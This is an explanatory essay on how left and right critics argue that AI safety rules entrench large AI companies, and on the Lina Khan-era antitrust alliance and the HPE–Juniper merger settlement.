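# Left–right convergence against AI safety regulation and its limits

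## Two arguments that AI safety rules protect large companies

Since 2023, left-wing critics of corporate power, libertarians, startup investors and some right-wing populists have all objected that safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence would protect the largest AI companies from competition. These groups agree on little else in American politics. They call the danger regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape rules or regulators to serve themselves, for example by keeping rivals out. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency that decided which airlines could fly which routes. The board went 40 years without approving a new trunk carrier, meaning a major airline on the main long-distance routes.

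The critics disagree about what should happen instead. Progressives mostly want tougher rules that the companies did not help write, while libertarians want few rules or none.

### The camps

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, nonprofits, donors and some company staff who want rules against catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. According to Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, the movement has asked for licences for frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), compulsory audits before release, and common safety standards across countries. Much of the suspicion about the movement arises because some of its members work at the companies that would need the licences.

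Antimonopoly progressives see concentrated corporate power as the main problem and want strong antitrust and consumer law. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, is the best known of them. Their most active research group on AI is the AI Now Institute in New York. The institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that people should worry less about whether ChatGPT is useful and more about whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, backed by Microsoft, is good for society.

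Libertarians oppose most economic regulation, including antitrust activism. The camp includes think tanks such as the Cato Institute and investors who borrow libertarian arguments about AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, and the startup funder Y Combinator speak for what they call Little Tech, meaning startups as a political interest distinct from Big Tech. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, presented the firm's Little Tech programme in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. These investors have a financial stake because they own shares in companies that the rules might burden.

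Populist conservatives, such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and former White House strategist Steve Bannon, distrust large technology companies and accept state action against them. Tran recounts that Bannon helped rally opposition to a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, calling the moratorium a giveaway to Silicon Valley, and that Hawley has proposed mandatory audits of algorithms.

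Populist conservatives and libertarians both sit on the right and distrust a new AI agency, but they often disagree on antitrust. Libertarians see a government suit to break up Google as one more intervention in a market, while populist conservatives may well support it. The second Trump administration has contained both impulses. The AI Now Institute observed in 2025 that the administration kept up the federal cases against Google and Meta while giving the AI industry an "all systems go" message.

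### How the charge arose in 2023

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also called for safety standards with tests for whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping, and for independent auditors to check the results (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*, Tech Policy Press).

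Altman also said that a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to apply, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted a lighter framework for startups, open-source projects and independent researchers. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

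Witnesses and senators also raised the worry about capture at the same hearing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported a new agency, warned Welch that rules might do nothing for safety and still "keep out the little players", because only big companies could bear the burden. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, said that rules can enable "the big guys to get bigger". Hawley said that agencies usually end up "captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and asked why Congress should not just let injured people sue. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman gave an answer likely to reinforce any existing suspicion of a bid for a protected market. He said that only a small number of providers would be able to make the most advanced models, and that this had benefits as well as dangers, since there would be fewer companies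 to watch.

Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of a16z, turned the suspicion into a theory the following month in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed the idea of "bootleggers and Baptists", which the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. In Andreessen's version, as summarised by Fortune (2023), devout Christians wanted Prohibition in the United States because they believed alcohol was ruining the country, and criminals wanted it because they stood to get rich selling alcohol illegally. In the essay, the Baptists of AI are people who sincerely fear it, and the bootleggers are those who would profit from restrictions. Andreessen adds that people who receive salaries or grants for warning about AI are probably bootleggers too.

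The theory predicts that the Bootleggers win. Sincere reformers create the demand for a law, and companies with money at stake then shape its contents. The result is a cartel and what Andreessen calls "insulation from competition". His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. He writes that the banks that were too big to fail in 2008 are now much larger. This is at best weak evidence for the theory, because banks can grow for many reasons and these might have grown as much without the law.

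The left's argument came from the AI Now Institute, which in April 2023 had already described AI as a matter of power concentrating in Big Tech. Two years later, the institute argued that fear of human extinction had dominated the 2023 policy debate and drawn attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Governments that took the fear seriously needed technical expertise, which the companies had. According to AI Now, this served to "further cement government relationships with the tech industry". Most safety work stayed voluntary, and the new AI Safety Institutes in Britain and the United States developed their testing standards with firms such as Anthropic and Scale AI. Kak and Myers West, AI Now's co-executive directors, also called the nine AI "insight forums" convened by Senate leader Chuck Schumer a "stalling tactic" dominated by industry.

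AI Now's evidence shows that officials and companies worked closely together. It gives weaker support to the claim that attention to extinction risk caused the lack of binding law. Congress also passed almost nothing on discrimination, fraud or privacy in those years, so the lack of binding law probably had other causes.

Andreessen and AI Now were therefore describing two kinds of capture. Andreessen meant a strict rule that shuts out small rivals, while AI Now meant a rule that companies help to write and that is so weak it hardly constrains them.

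### The fixed-cost argument

The barrier version rests on an argument about costs. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, repeated it in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his charge that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. He calls an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments where Americans wait in line for driving licences.

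In premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Large AI companies ask for safety rules.
2. Compliance is largely a fixed cost, about the same for a small firm as for a large one.
3. A fixed cost weighs more heavily on a small firm.
4. So the rules entrench the large companies.

Suppose a law requires a yearly audit that costs $2 million regardless of the firm's size.

| Yearly revenue (invented) | Cost of audit (invented) | Share of revenue |
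| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | $2 million | 10% |
| $200 million | $2 million | 1% |
| $2 billion | $2 million | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | $2 million | 0.01% |

The audit could consume the whole profit of the firm with $20 million in revenue but would barely affect the firm with $20 billion. The large firm would even gain if the customers it took from weakened rivals brought in more than $2 million of profit. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it explains why a selfish company might ask for a rule that costs it money.

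The arithmetic is sound. Whether it describes AI depends on the premises, and each of them needs qualification.

The record on whether large companies ask for rules is mixed. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside Altman in 2023, told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think the country needed a new AI agency. Two years later Altman's own emphasis had changed, and he told the Senate that the country needed regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). The AI Now Institute notes that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that applied only to developers of the largest models, just fifteen months after his first testimony. Anthropic also opposed the bill at first, then gave it hedged support. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that the company later endorsed a far weaker California law, SB 53. A company that wanted a barrier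 to competitors should have preferred the stricter bill. This history fits AI Now's account of weak rules better than Andreessen's account of strict ones.

An audit of a single model probably costs about the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. Other duties grow with the business. A company that must monitor misuse or report incidents will do more of both as it gains customers, and the cost of liability depends on the harm done. The premise that compliance costs are fixed holds for licences and audits, which the safety movement requests most often, but it holds less well for these other duties.

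Lawmakers can also exempt small firms from the cost. According to Kahn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Sacks and another investor, Gavin Baker, in reply that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. In the invented example, an exemption for firms with less than $500 million in revenue would cut the small firm's share from 10% to zero and leave the largest firm's at 0.01%. A firm that grew to $500 million would start to pay 0.4%.

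Exemptions do not fully answer the objection. Legislators can lower a threshold later, and a threshold based on capability, which Altman prefers, would cover a small company that built a very capable model. Such companies may be rare, though, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, which Amodei himself named as a reason AI tends to concentrate economic power. If a hypothetical training run costs $1 billion, a $2 million audit adds only 0.2%, and a company that can raise the billion can raise the rest. Delay is arguably a bigger threat to a newcomer than fees are. A startup with a single product earns nothing from it while an agency decides whether to approve it, whereas a large company has other products to sell.

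The argument also treats the companies as the main source of demand for safety rules. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives evidence against this. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn the public. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

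The movement does not always follow the companies either. In October 2026, a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices leaked to the press. Mowshowitz (2026) attacked the bill from the safety side in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that it showed the company would settle for far too little.

This is strong evidence against a conspiracy. It is weaker evidence against Andreessen's theory, in which the Bootleggers can get their cartel even if the Baptists are entirely sincere, so judging whether a rule protects incumbents requires examining the rule itself. Concern about extinction also doesn't imply support for any particular law. Of the surveyed researchers, 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but someone can want that without supporting a licensing agency.

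Even a rule that favours large companies may be worth having. Kahn gives the example of restaurants. Big chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety and labour law than a family restaurant does, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules than without them. The example does not establish that AI rules are also worth having, because nearly everyone accepts that bad food makes people ill, while the camps disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Andreessen thinks the idea of AI deciding to kill people is a category error, so in his view any loss of competition would bring no benefit. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe, which Alexander gives as between 10% and 50%, could accept considerable market concentration in exchange for a modest reduction in the danger.

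### Opposite remedies in 2026

Progressives worry about who writes the rules. In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, and also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Barrett (2026) described the chief executives' warnings as misdirection in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, published on the same day in September, four days after Amodei had called for slower AI development. Barrett wrote that if Amodei believes progress is too fast, Anthropic can slow down by itself, and that Congress should meanwhile pass "democratically mandated rules". Barrett suspects that the companies talk about regulation to delay it, while Sacks suspects that they want it. These suspicions are hard to reconcile unless they concern different rules.

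Anthropic's draft bill gave progressives something specific to criticize. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Politico reporting cited in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026). Merchant called the bill a bad joke. When OpenAI's chief global affairs officer published an essay on AI policy that autumn, Kate Brennan of AI Now objected that a private company was advocating policies "for its own benefit" (AI Now Institute, *Related Press*).

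AI Now instead wants a "zero trust" agenda, which *Artificial Power* describes as bright-line rules against the most harmful uses, regulation at every stage from development to deployment, and no role for the industry in evaluating itself. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin would intervene earlier. Their paper *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on experience with tobacco, pharmaceuticals and oil to recommend binding rules on contacts between government and industry.

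Keeping companies out of the drafting would not guarantee that the regulator stayed independent afterwards. The Civil Aeronautics Board is a warning about how regulators behave over decades, whoever wrote the statute. Blumenthal raised a related problem in 2023 when he told the witnesses that the companies' scientists would easily outmatch a new agency without scientific expertise of its own.

Libertarians conclude from such difficulties that the agency should not exist. According to Kahn, Sacks argued that any AI regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval and would handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits. Sacks said that Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to spread widely, while he and his allies think its power is a reason not to leave it in a few hands. Kahn replied that some of China's existing AI laws, such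 as those on labelling, are already stricter than American ones.

Andreessen had drawn the same conclusion in 2023. He ends *Why AI Will Save the World* by urging that big AI companies be free to build as fast as they can, as long as the government does not protect them as a cartel. His firm, a16z, likewise writes in an undated essay on policymakers and builders that advocacy groups which talk about protecting the public often help "entrench the incumbents". At the Cato Institute, the technology policy fellow Jennifer Huddleston has discussed the federal government's dispute with Anthropic and how public fears make restrictive AI policy more attractive to politicians.

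This remedy also has a gap, because the absence of safety rules will not be enough to keep the market open if the need for computing power tends to concentrate economic power. AI Now and Amodei both hold that it does, though Amodei distinguishes this from saying that only one or a few companies will exist. Antitrust enforcement might keep the market open, but libertarians generally oppose that too. Conservatives are divided on this point. Hawley's alternative in 2023 was a federal right to sue AI companies. Erickson, in the text that The Patriot Post (2026) ran, wanted antitrust law left in force against AI companies that would otherwise "form a cartel".

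If Congress passed a strict audit law for the largest developers and gave no company a say in it, Barrett and AI Now would get much of what they ask for. Sacks would still object, because the models would have to wait for approval.

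## Lina Khan and her conservative admirers

Antimonopoly progressives and populist conservatives came closer to an alliance on antitrust than on any other remedy. The alliance formed around Lina Khan, who in 2021 took over the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Khan had made her name as a student at Yale Law School with a 2017 paper on Amazon. She rejected the consumer welfare standard, under which American courts and agencies had for decades judged mergers and business conduct mainly by their effect on consumers, above all on prices. Her neo-Brandeisian school, named after Justice Louis Brandeis, also considers the power that large companies gain over rivals, workers and government.

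### RemedyFest

On 27 February 2024, Y Combinator and the venture capital fund Bloomberg Beta held RemedyFest, an antitrust conference in Washington. The Washington Examiner's *Vance says FTC’s Lina Khan doing ‘pretty good job’* reports that Khan appeared there alongside Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio. Vance said that many Republican colleagues thought Khan was up to something evil, but he saw her as one of the few people in the Biden administration "doing a pretty good job". The Hill's *Vance: Biden FTC chief is ‘doing a pretty good job’* also reports his reason, which Khan could have given herself. He wanted a market with real choices and new products, and he thought competition policy should not be "so obsessed on pricing power" that it ignored everything else.

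In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) in turn named Warren and Vance among the leaders "at the forefront" of a renewed interest in antitrust, and credited them with legislation to make banking more competitive.

Most of her speech concerned startups and the companies that stand between them and their customers. An app store can charge a startup high fees, make its product hard to find, copy its idea or reject it without notice. Investors who expect this may decline to fund the startup. Khan argued that past enforcement had opened such markets. In 1956 the government settled a case against AT&T by requiring the company to license its existing patents royalty-free, and young, small firms built on those patents. She said the 1998 suit against Microsoft cleared the way for Google.

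Khan also cited a recent example, the FTC's suit to stop Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, from buying the chip designer Arm. Both companies then prospered separately. This is weaker evidence than the AT&T case, because demand for AI chips was helping the whole industry and might have helped a merged company just as much.

Khan treated AI as the next market that a few companies might close to competitors. The FTC had opened an inquiry into the investments and partnerships between the largest cloud providers and AI developers. Khan wanted to stop powerful firms from controlling the cloud computing and chips that their rivals need. She also wanted some sensitive personal data kept out of model training altogether. She said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", a principle the FTC also applied in its consumer cases.

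Khan's speech at Y Combinator did not discuss licences for AI models, safety audits or catastrophic risk. She warned that companies were already shutting startups out, whereas Marc Andreessen had warned in an essay the previous year that a regulator would do so. Her hosts could agree with either warning. She told them that tech companies are not one bloc with the same interests, which is also the idea behind Little Tech.

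### The Khanservatives

A month after RemedyFest, the Wall Street Journal called Khan's Republican supporters "Khanservatives", according to Steidler's *‘Khanservatives’ Have Radical Economic Beliefs*. The best-known were Vance, Senator Josh Hawley and Representative Matt Gaetz of Florida. Salon's *The Lina Khan approach will quickly die* (2024) also names Ken Buck, a former congressman from Colorado. Ahmari (2025), the US editor of the online magazine UnHerd, writes that young Republican staffers adopted the name.

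Khan had sought this support. NOTUS's *The Biden Official With MAGA Admirers* describes her appearing with Gaetz on the conservative channel Newsmax and speaking to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation. She and Gaetz had worked together years earlier on the House antitrust subcommittee. Gaetz told NOTUS that her work against data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, had been very important, and that he hoped it would continue under Trump. Hawley liked the "renewed vigor" on antitrust but called her leadership a "mixed bag" because there was infighting at the agency and she had been more political than he wanted.

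Khan's conservative admirers were a minority in the Republican Party. Senator Ted Cruz called her "extreme and radical" in the same article, and Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, said she had been terrible.

Vance still supported Khan, with reservations, after he joined Trump's ticket. In the Washington Examiner's *Vance praises Biden-appointed FTC Chairwoman Khan for avoiding ‘ridiculous woke stuff’*, he says that she was right to worry about large technology companies and concentrated power, but that she was sometimes too aggressive with smaller companies and that this hindered capital formation. This matters to venture investors, who often make their money when a large company buys a startup and may invest less if the government blocks such purchases. Khan replied at RemedyFest that investors also hold back when a monopolist could crush the startup. Both effects are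 plausible, and neither Vance nor Khan offered figures to show which is larger.

Conservatives also admired Khan for reasons few progressives shared. Four days before RemedyFest, Vance called for the government to break up Google after its AI image generator changed the races of historical figures. He described Google as a progressive company with monopolistic control of information, and said this mattered more than any other question of election integrity. *Lina Khan Khantroversy and Khanservatives*, the law firm Steptoe's survey of opinion about her, quotes Vance praising Khan for going after companies that "monopolize what we're allowed to say". Legal Dive reported that many of her conservative supporters had also turned against big business over its diversity and environmental programmes.

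Khan's conservative admirers thus complained about AI mainly over speech. A law requiring audits for dangerous capabilities would not have addressed Vance's complaint about Google's image generator, and he did not ask for one or praise Khan for opposing one. Conservatives agreed with Khan about the size of the companies, their treatment of smaller firms, and mergers.

Even when both sides wanted to break up Google or Meta, they wanted different results. At RemedyFest, Vance worried that some of his allies on competition were "a little too pro-censorship". Many progressives complained that social media platforms removed too little misinformation. Vance would have hoped for a break-up to reduce moderation of political speech, and many progressives would have hoped for it to increase moderation.

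In *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, published in the conservative student magazine The Harvard Salient, Bannon complains that the "oligarchs" cite Chinese competition in AI to argue that they should be allowed to grow without Khan breaking them up, and to ask for a $500 billion bailout. Like David Sacks in his charge against Anthropic, Bannon is accusing AI companies of using fear to win favours from the government. But he objects to the absence of antitrust enforcement, whereas Sacks was objecting to rules.

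### The free-market case against Khan and Vance

Libertarians attacked both Khan and her Republican supporters. RealClearMarkets' *Elon Musk Needs to Have a Talk With Trump's Khanservatives* (2025) defines a Khanservative as a conservative who thinks the right must adopt her aggressive approach, and counts Vance as one. Charles Sauer, president of the free-market Market Institute, objected that people like Vance saw antitrust as a way to punish "woke" companies. In an article that the Market Institute promoted, Norm Singleton thought the second Trump administration was using Khan's methods against its political opponents. Steidler, who writes for the Lexington Institute, warned Republicans that praising Khan strengthened the Biden administration's economic programme.

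*A Tale of Two Populisms*, a paper from the free-market American Institute for Economic Research, gives the fullest version of the argument. It criticises Khan's school and the national conservatives, represented by Ahmari, for turning antitrust into a political weapon. It follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that new products and firms regularly displace dominant ones, and that the prospect of temporary monopoly profits helps drive innovation.

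The paper also disputes an argument about democracy made by Khan's school, which holds that concentrated economic power becomes political power. It replies that car dealers have great influence through their trade association although no dealer dominates the market, while a small drug company may have a monopoly on one patented medicine and no political influence. These examples show that market power and political power can exist without each other. But Khan's argument depends on the claim that very large companies have unusual influence, and the examples do not refute that.

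The paper also argues that technology markets do not always end up controlled by one firm, because customers can use several services at once, as many passengers do with Uber and Lyft. It cites AI as an example, since AI has brought Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta into competition with one another and with newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Khan's inquiry into cloud partnerships is relevant here because OpenAI and Anthropic both took large investments from Microsoft or from companies among those four. They may still compete hard with their investors, but they are less independent than the example suggests.

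The paper also cites research finding that innovation rises with market concentration up to a point and then falls, and it concludes that "big is definitely not bad" for innovation. The research supports a weaker conclusion, that more concentration goes with more innovation only below that point. To judge whether a merger would help innovation, a regulator would have to know whether the market was below or above that point, and the general pattern alone doesn't show this for AI.

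The paper ends its case against both populisms with China, arguing that hostility to large technology firms would damage the companies that American technological leadership depends on. Bannon rejected this reasoning, and it came up again in the second Trump administration's most contentious merger case.

### Hopes and doubts in early 2025

Trump did not keep Khan, but his appointments encouraged her. He chose Gail Slater, who had been Vance's economic adviser in the Senate, to head the Antitrust Division. At her confirmation hearing Slater warned against "private tyranny", by which she meant coercion by powerful companies. The Senate confirmed her on 11 March 2025 by 78 votes to 19, and Rand Paul of Kentucky was the only Republican to vote against her. The new administration also kept the merger guidelines that Khan and the Justice Department had issued in 2023, which angered the US Chamber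 of Commerce. Khan later told Ahmari that the first months had suggested "much more continuity" with her own approach.

Vance's influence appeared to extend to Khan's old agency, the FTC. Some Republicans privately noted that its new chair, Andrew Ferguson, regularly called it the "Trump-Vance FTC", according to Axios' *Vance allies set to flex antitrust muscle against Big Tech* (2025).

Bannon told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in January 2025 that he was a "huge supporter" of Khan, according to AlterNet's *Bannon is a 'huge supporter' of this Biden admin official*. On 2 April he and Khan attended a Y Combinator Little Tech summit in Washington and posed together for a photograph. Bannon called her "one of the more important political figures in this country". Hawley also spoke at the summit, about monopoly and making AI good for blue-collar workers, according to his office's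 *Hawley Calls for ‘Liberty and Prosperity-Enhancing’ Future at Tech Conference* (2025).

Khan was less hopeful by then. Trump had just fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. According to Axios, she told reporters at the summit that checking the power of monopolists requires a government, and that dismantling the administrative state was in "real tension" with that aim. She also said the test was whether tough talk about monopolies, which was easy, led to action. Bannon cited Slater and Ferguson as proof that Trump was serious, since "personnel is policy". The government's cases against Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta were all going ahead at that point, which gave him some evidence.

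### Slater and the Hewlett Packard Enterprise settlement

Slater gave strong enforcement a conservative justification. Proskauer, a law firm, notes that she titled her first major speech "The Conservative Roots of America First Antitrust Enforcement" and presented the Antitrust Division as an opponent of powerful "Goliaths". She applied this view to AI in September 2025. *US DOJ's Slater warns against regulating AI, says antitrust is better tool* (Vasant, 2025) reports that she argued regulation can hurt an industry if it comes too early, and that antitrust suits an emerging field better. Slater also warned that monopolists may use privacy as a pretext for keeping data from competitors.

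This was the closest a leading Khanservative came to making the charge against AI safety rules. Regulation sets duties in advance for a whole industry, and legislators may guess wrong about a technology that is still changing, whereas an antitrust case deals with a particular merger or course of conduct. Slater could therefore oppose early regulation and still support antitrust action against the largest companies, which separated her from Andreessen and Sacks. Khan wanted both antitrust cases and clear rules on how companies use data. Antitrust does little about dangers that don't come from market power, such as a small company in a competitive market releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

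Slater's alternative depended on a division that was free to bring cases, and by September 2025 she had already lost an important case. In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sold wireless networks to businesses and universities. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop the purchase because HPE and Juniper were the second- and third-largest suppliers in the United States and, together with the market leader, Cisco, held more than 70% of the market. Juniper's share in North America had risen from 1.7% in 2019 to 10.7% in 2024, helped by AI tools for managing networks.

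The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) describes how the case ended. HPE hired three advisers with connections to the administration. One of them, Mike Davis, was an old friend of Slater and had publicly welcomed the lawsuit, saying that a merger from three competitors to two required one. HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software to a competitor and drew up an "Invest in America" plan, with more than $70 billion of investment over five years.

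Slater's staff rejected the licence. Antitrust lawyers distinguish structural remedies, in which a company sells part of its business, from behavioural ones, in which it promises to act in a certain way. Selling Juniper's wireless business would have transferred its customers and market share to another owner. A software licence would have helped a rival build a product but left HPE with all the customers. The division therefore asked for the sale of Juniper's whole business line for campuses and branch offices, including wireless networks.

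Roger Alford, one of Slater's deputies, testified that she objected vehemently to putting the investment plan into a merger settlement. He said Slater told him that Davis then threatened her, saying, "I will destroy your job at the DOJ." Alford's account of the threat is second-hand, and the department later fired him. But the court noted that neither the government nor HPE meaningfully contested the states' detailed account of how the settlement came about, for which Alford was an important witness.

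At a meeting on 5 June 2025, HPE argued that larger American companies would serve national security. Slater disagreed. Afterwards, Alford shook hands with everyone present and told each of them, "No more lobbyists. I'm serious." HPE took its case to their superiors, Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff, and Stanley Woodward, its acting associate attorney general. The company and Woodward reached a settlement on 27 June, less than two weeks before the trial was due to start.

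HPE agreed to license the software and sell Instant On, a business that mainly served small companies. Slater's staff had already judged that sale an inadequate remedy. The final text no longer included the investment plan. William Rinner, another deputy, had promised in a speech that the division would not "hash out merger settlements over martinis". A few weeks later, in July, the department dismissed him and Alford for what it called insubordination.

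The attorneys general of twelve states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the settlement. The court approved it on 12 August 2026, but found that HPE had failed to disclose contacts with national security officials and that the government had failed to disclose other remedies it had considered. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responded in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* that "Americans deserve better". The judge could decide only whether the settlement served the public interest. HPE and Juniper had fairly low market shares, so the government might have lost at trial, and it might have dropped the case entirely if the court had rejected the settlement. Career staff may even have advised against suing.

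The ruling makes the merger itself a doubtful example of lax enforcement. The evidence about how the department made its decision is much stronger. The officials who ran the case concluded that the remedy was inadequate, but the company obtained it from their superiors.

### Slater's departure

Slater left on 12 February 2026, after less than a year in office. She called it a resignation, but Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* (2026) reports that the White House had asked for it. An official told the ABA Journal that Trump backed her removal (*Justice Department's head of antitrust resigns amid tensions on enforcement*).

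Several disputes preceded Slater's ouster. In January the Justice Department let the estate agency Compass buy its largest rival, Anywhere Real Estate, although Slater and her lawyers had recommended an in-depth review. Slater also resisted a settlement with the concert company Live Nation, which the government had sued to force the sale of Ticketmaster. Semafor's *US government’s antitrust chief ousted* (2026) reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi overruled Slater on a personnel decision a week before she left. Mizelle, who had also left the department by then, suggested that Slater had put a personal agenda before the president's priorities. Davis, whom Live Nation had also hired, wrote "Good Riddance". Senator Elizabeth Warren said the ouster looked like corruption in *Warren Statement on Trump DOJ Ousting Top Antitrust Official* (2026).

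Semafor reported that Vance, her former employer and the most powerful Khanservative, stayed out of the dispute. Arthur Schwartz, one of HPE's advisers, was reportedly a close confidant of Vance.

Live Nation's shares rose by as much as 5.8% on news of her departure. The department soon settled with the company, but a group of states continued the case. In April 2026 a federal jury found that Live Nation had broken antimonopoly law, which suggests that the department could have won the case it settled. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, the antitrust division's acting head, was proud of the settlement and also called the verdict "great and historic".

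Woodward, who had negotiated the HPE settlement, took direct charge of the division that summer, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*. In Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*, he defends the influence of political appointees, saying it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders simply to defer to unelected officials. His argument has some force, because voters can hold a president responsible for enforcement and cannot remove a career lawyer. But it does not explain why a company's lobbyists should reach those leaders after the division has refused them.

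Trump nominated Adam Candeub, a prominent critic of Big Tech, to succeed Slater. Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence* reports that several Democrats questioned his independence at a Senate hearing in August 2026. Slater planned to return to private practice. *Trump antitrust chief Gail Slater plans a comeback* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) reports that she had discussed advising companies that wanted to win merger approval from an unpredictable administration.

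### Why the alliance weakened

Khan had criticized the administration before Slater lost her job. In August 2025 she told Ahmari that it had gone back to approving "really problematic mergers" and accepting flimsy promises from the companies, and she mentioned allegations that lobbyists were taking over the process. She said a real commitment to economic populism requires a willingness to upset rich and powerful people. When Ahmari asked which politicians she found most congenial, Khan named an independent and three left-wing candidates, including Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New York, but no Republicans.

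Khan also thought companies had learned to offer cultural concessions in place of competition. They had once advertised their environmental and diversity commitments, but under Trump they promised to end diversity programmes and then won approval for their mergers. She said that when she ran the FTC, she had made clear that environmental and social commitments could not excuse an illegal merger.

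By November 2025 the change had reached AI policy. That month the Justice Department approved Google's $32 billion purchase of the cybersecurity company Wiz. Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance* presents the approval as part of a general easing of merger enforcement. The approval alone is weak evidence of that, because Slater still headed the antitrust division and a search company's purchase of a security company may have raised few legal problems.

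Axios also asked Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative populist think tank, to explain the White House's shift. His uncharitable explanation was that technology executives had "cozied up to the White House" and were controlling its decisions. His charitable one was that AI is so new and disruptive that the government has to pause and rethink technology regulation. He added that some people in the White House shared his group's worries about market power and addictive products for children, but that the people who influenced Trump on AI did not.

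The FTC denied that it had become lenient. Its spokesman, Joe Simonson, said the agency was proud to support Trump's agenda of keeping the United States a leader in technology, including AI, and proud of holding lawbreakers accountable "no matter how big or small". The continuing cases against the largest companies give some support to the claim about accountability.

Littlejohn's charitable explanation could account for caution about AI companies, but not for concert tickets or estate agencies, where the administration also overrode or removed the people who wanted stricter enforcement. National security came up in the HPE case, but the decisive steps were private meetings between a company and senior officials. The uncharitable explanation fits more of the record, although most of the direct evidence for it comes from that one case.

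Techdirt's *MAGA’s Always Bogus “Antitrust Movement” Comes To A Screeching Halt* (2026) calls the right's interest in antitrust a lie from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the actions of Slater, Alford and Rinner, who risked their jobs for it and lost them. The charge is more plausible for politicians who wanted to use antitrust to gain leverage in the argument over speech. Axios observed that conservative lawmakers had mostly used antitrust to press complaints about speech, and that these became less urgent once the companies changed their posture towards Trump. The companies had paid millions to settle disputes with him over content and had donated to his White House ballroom. A change in Google's behaviour could satisfy a conservative who wanted to break it up because it suppressed conservative views, but not Khan, who objected to the company's power.

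Libertarians could claim that the HPE case supports their warning that companies will hire officials' friends if those officials have wide discretion over mergers. Khan would answer that the division's professional staff resisted the pressure and their political superiors gave in. Courts could limit this discretion by narrowing antitrust law, as libertarians would like, or by applying the firm presumptions against large mergers that Khan favoured.

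The friendship between Khan and Bannon ended over immigration. After Mamdani won the New York election in November 2025, he chose Khan to help lead his transition team. Bannon called for the Department of Homeland Security to investigate whether Mamdani, a US citizen born in Uganda, was in the country legally. Axios treated this as a sign that the alliance against Big Tech was collapsing, but Bannon did not change his mind about the tech companies. In September 2026 he joined Senator Bernie Sanders at a Washington summit on the dangers of AI (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

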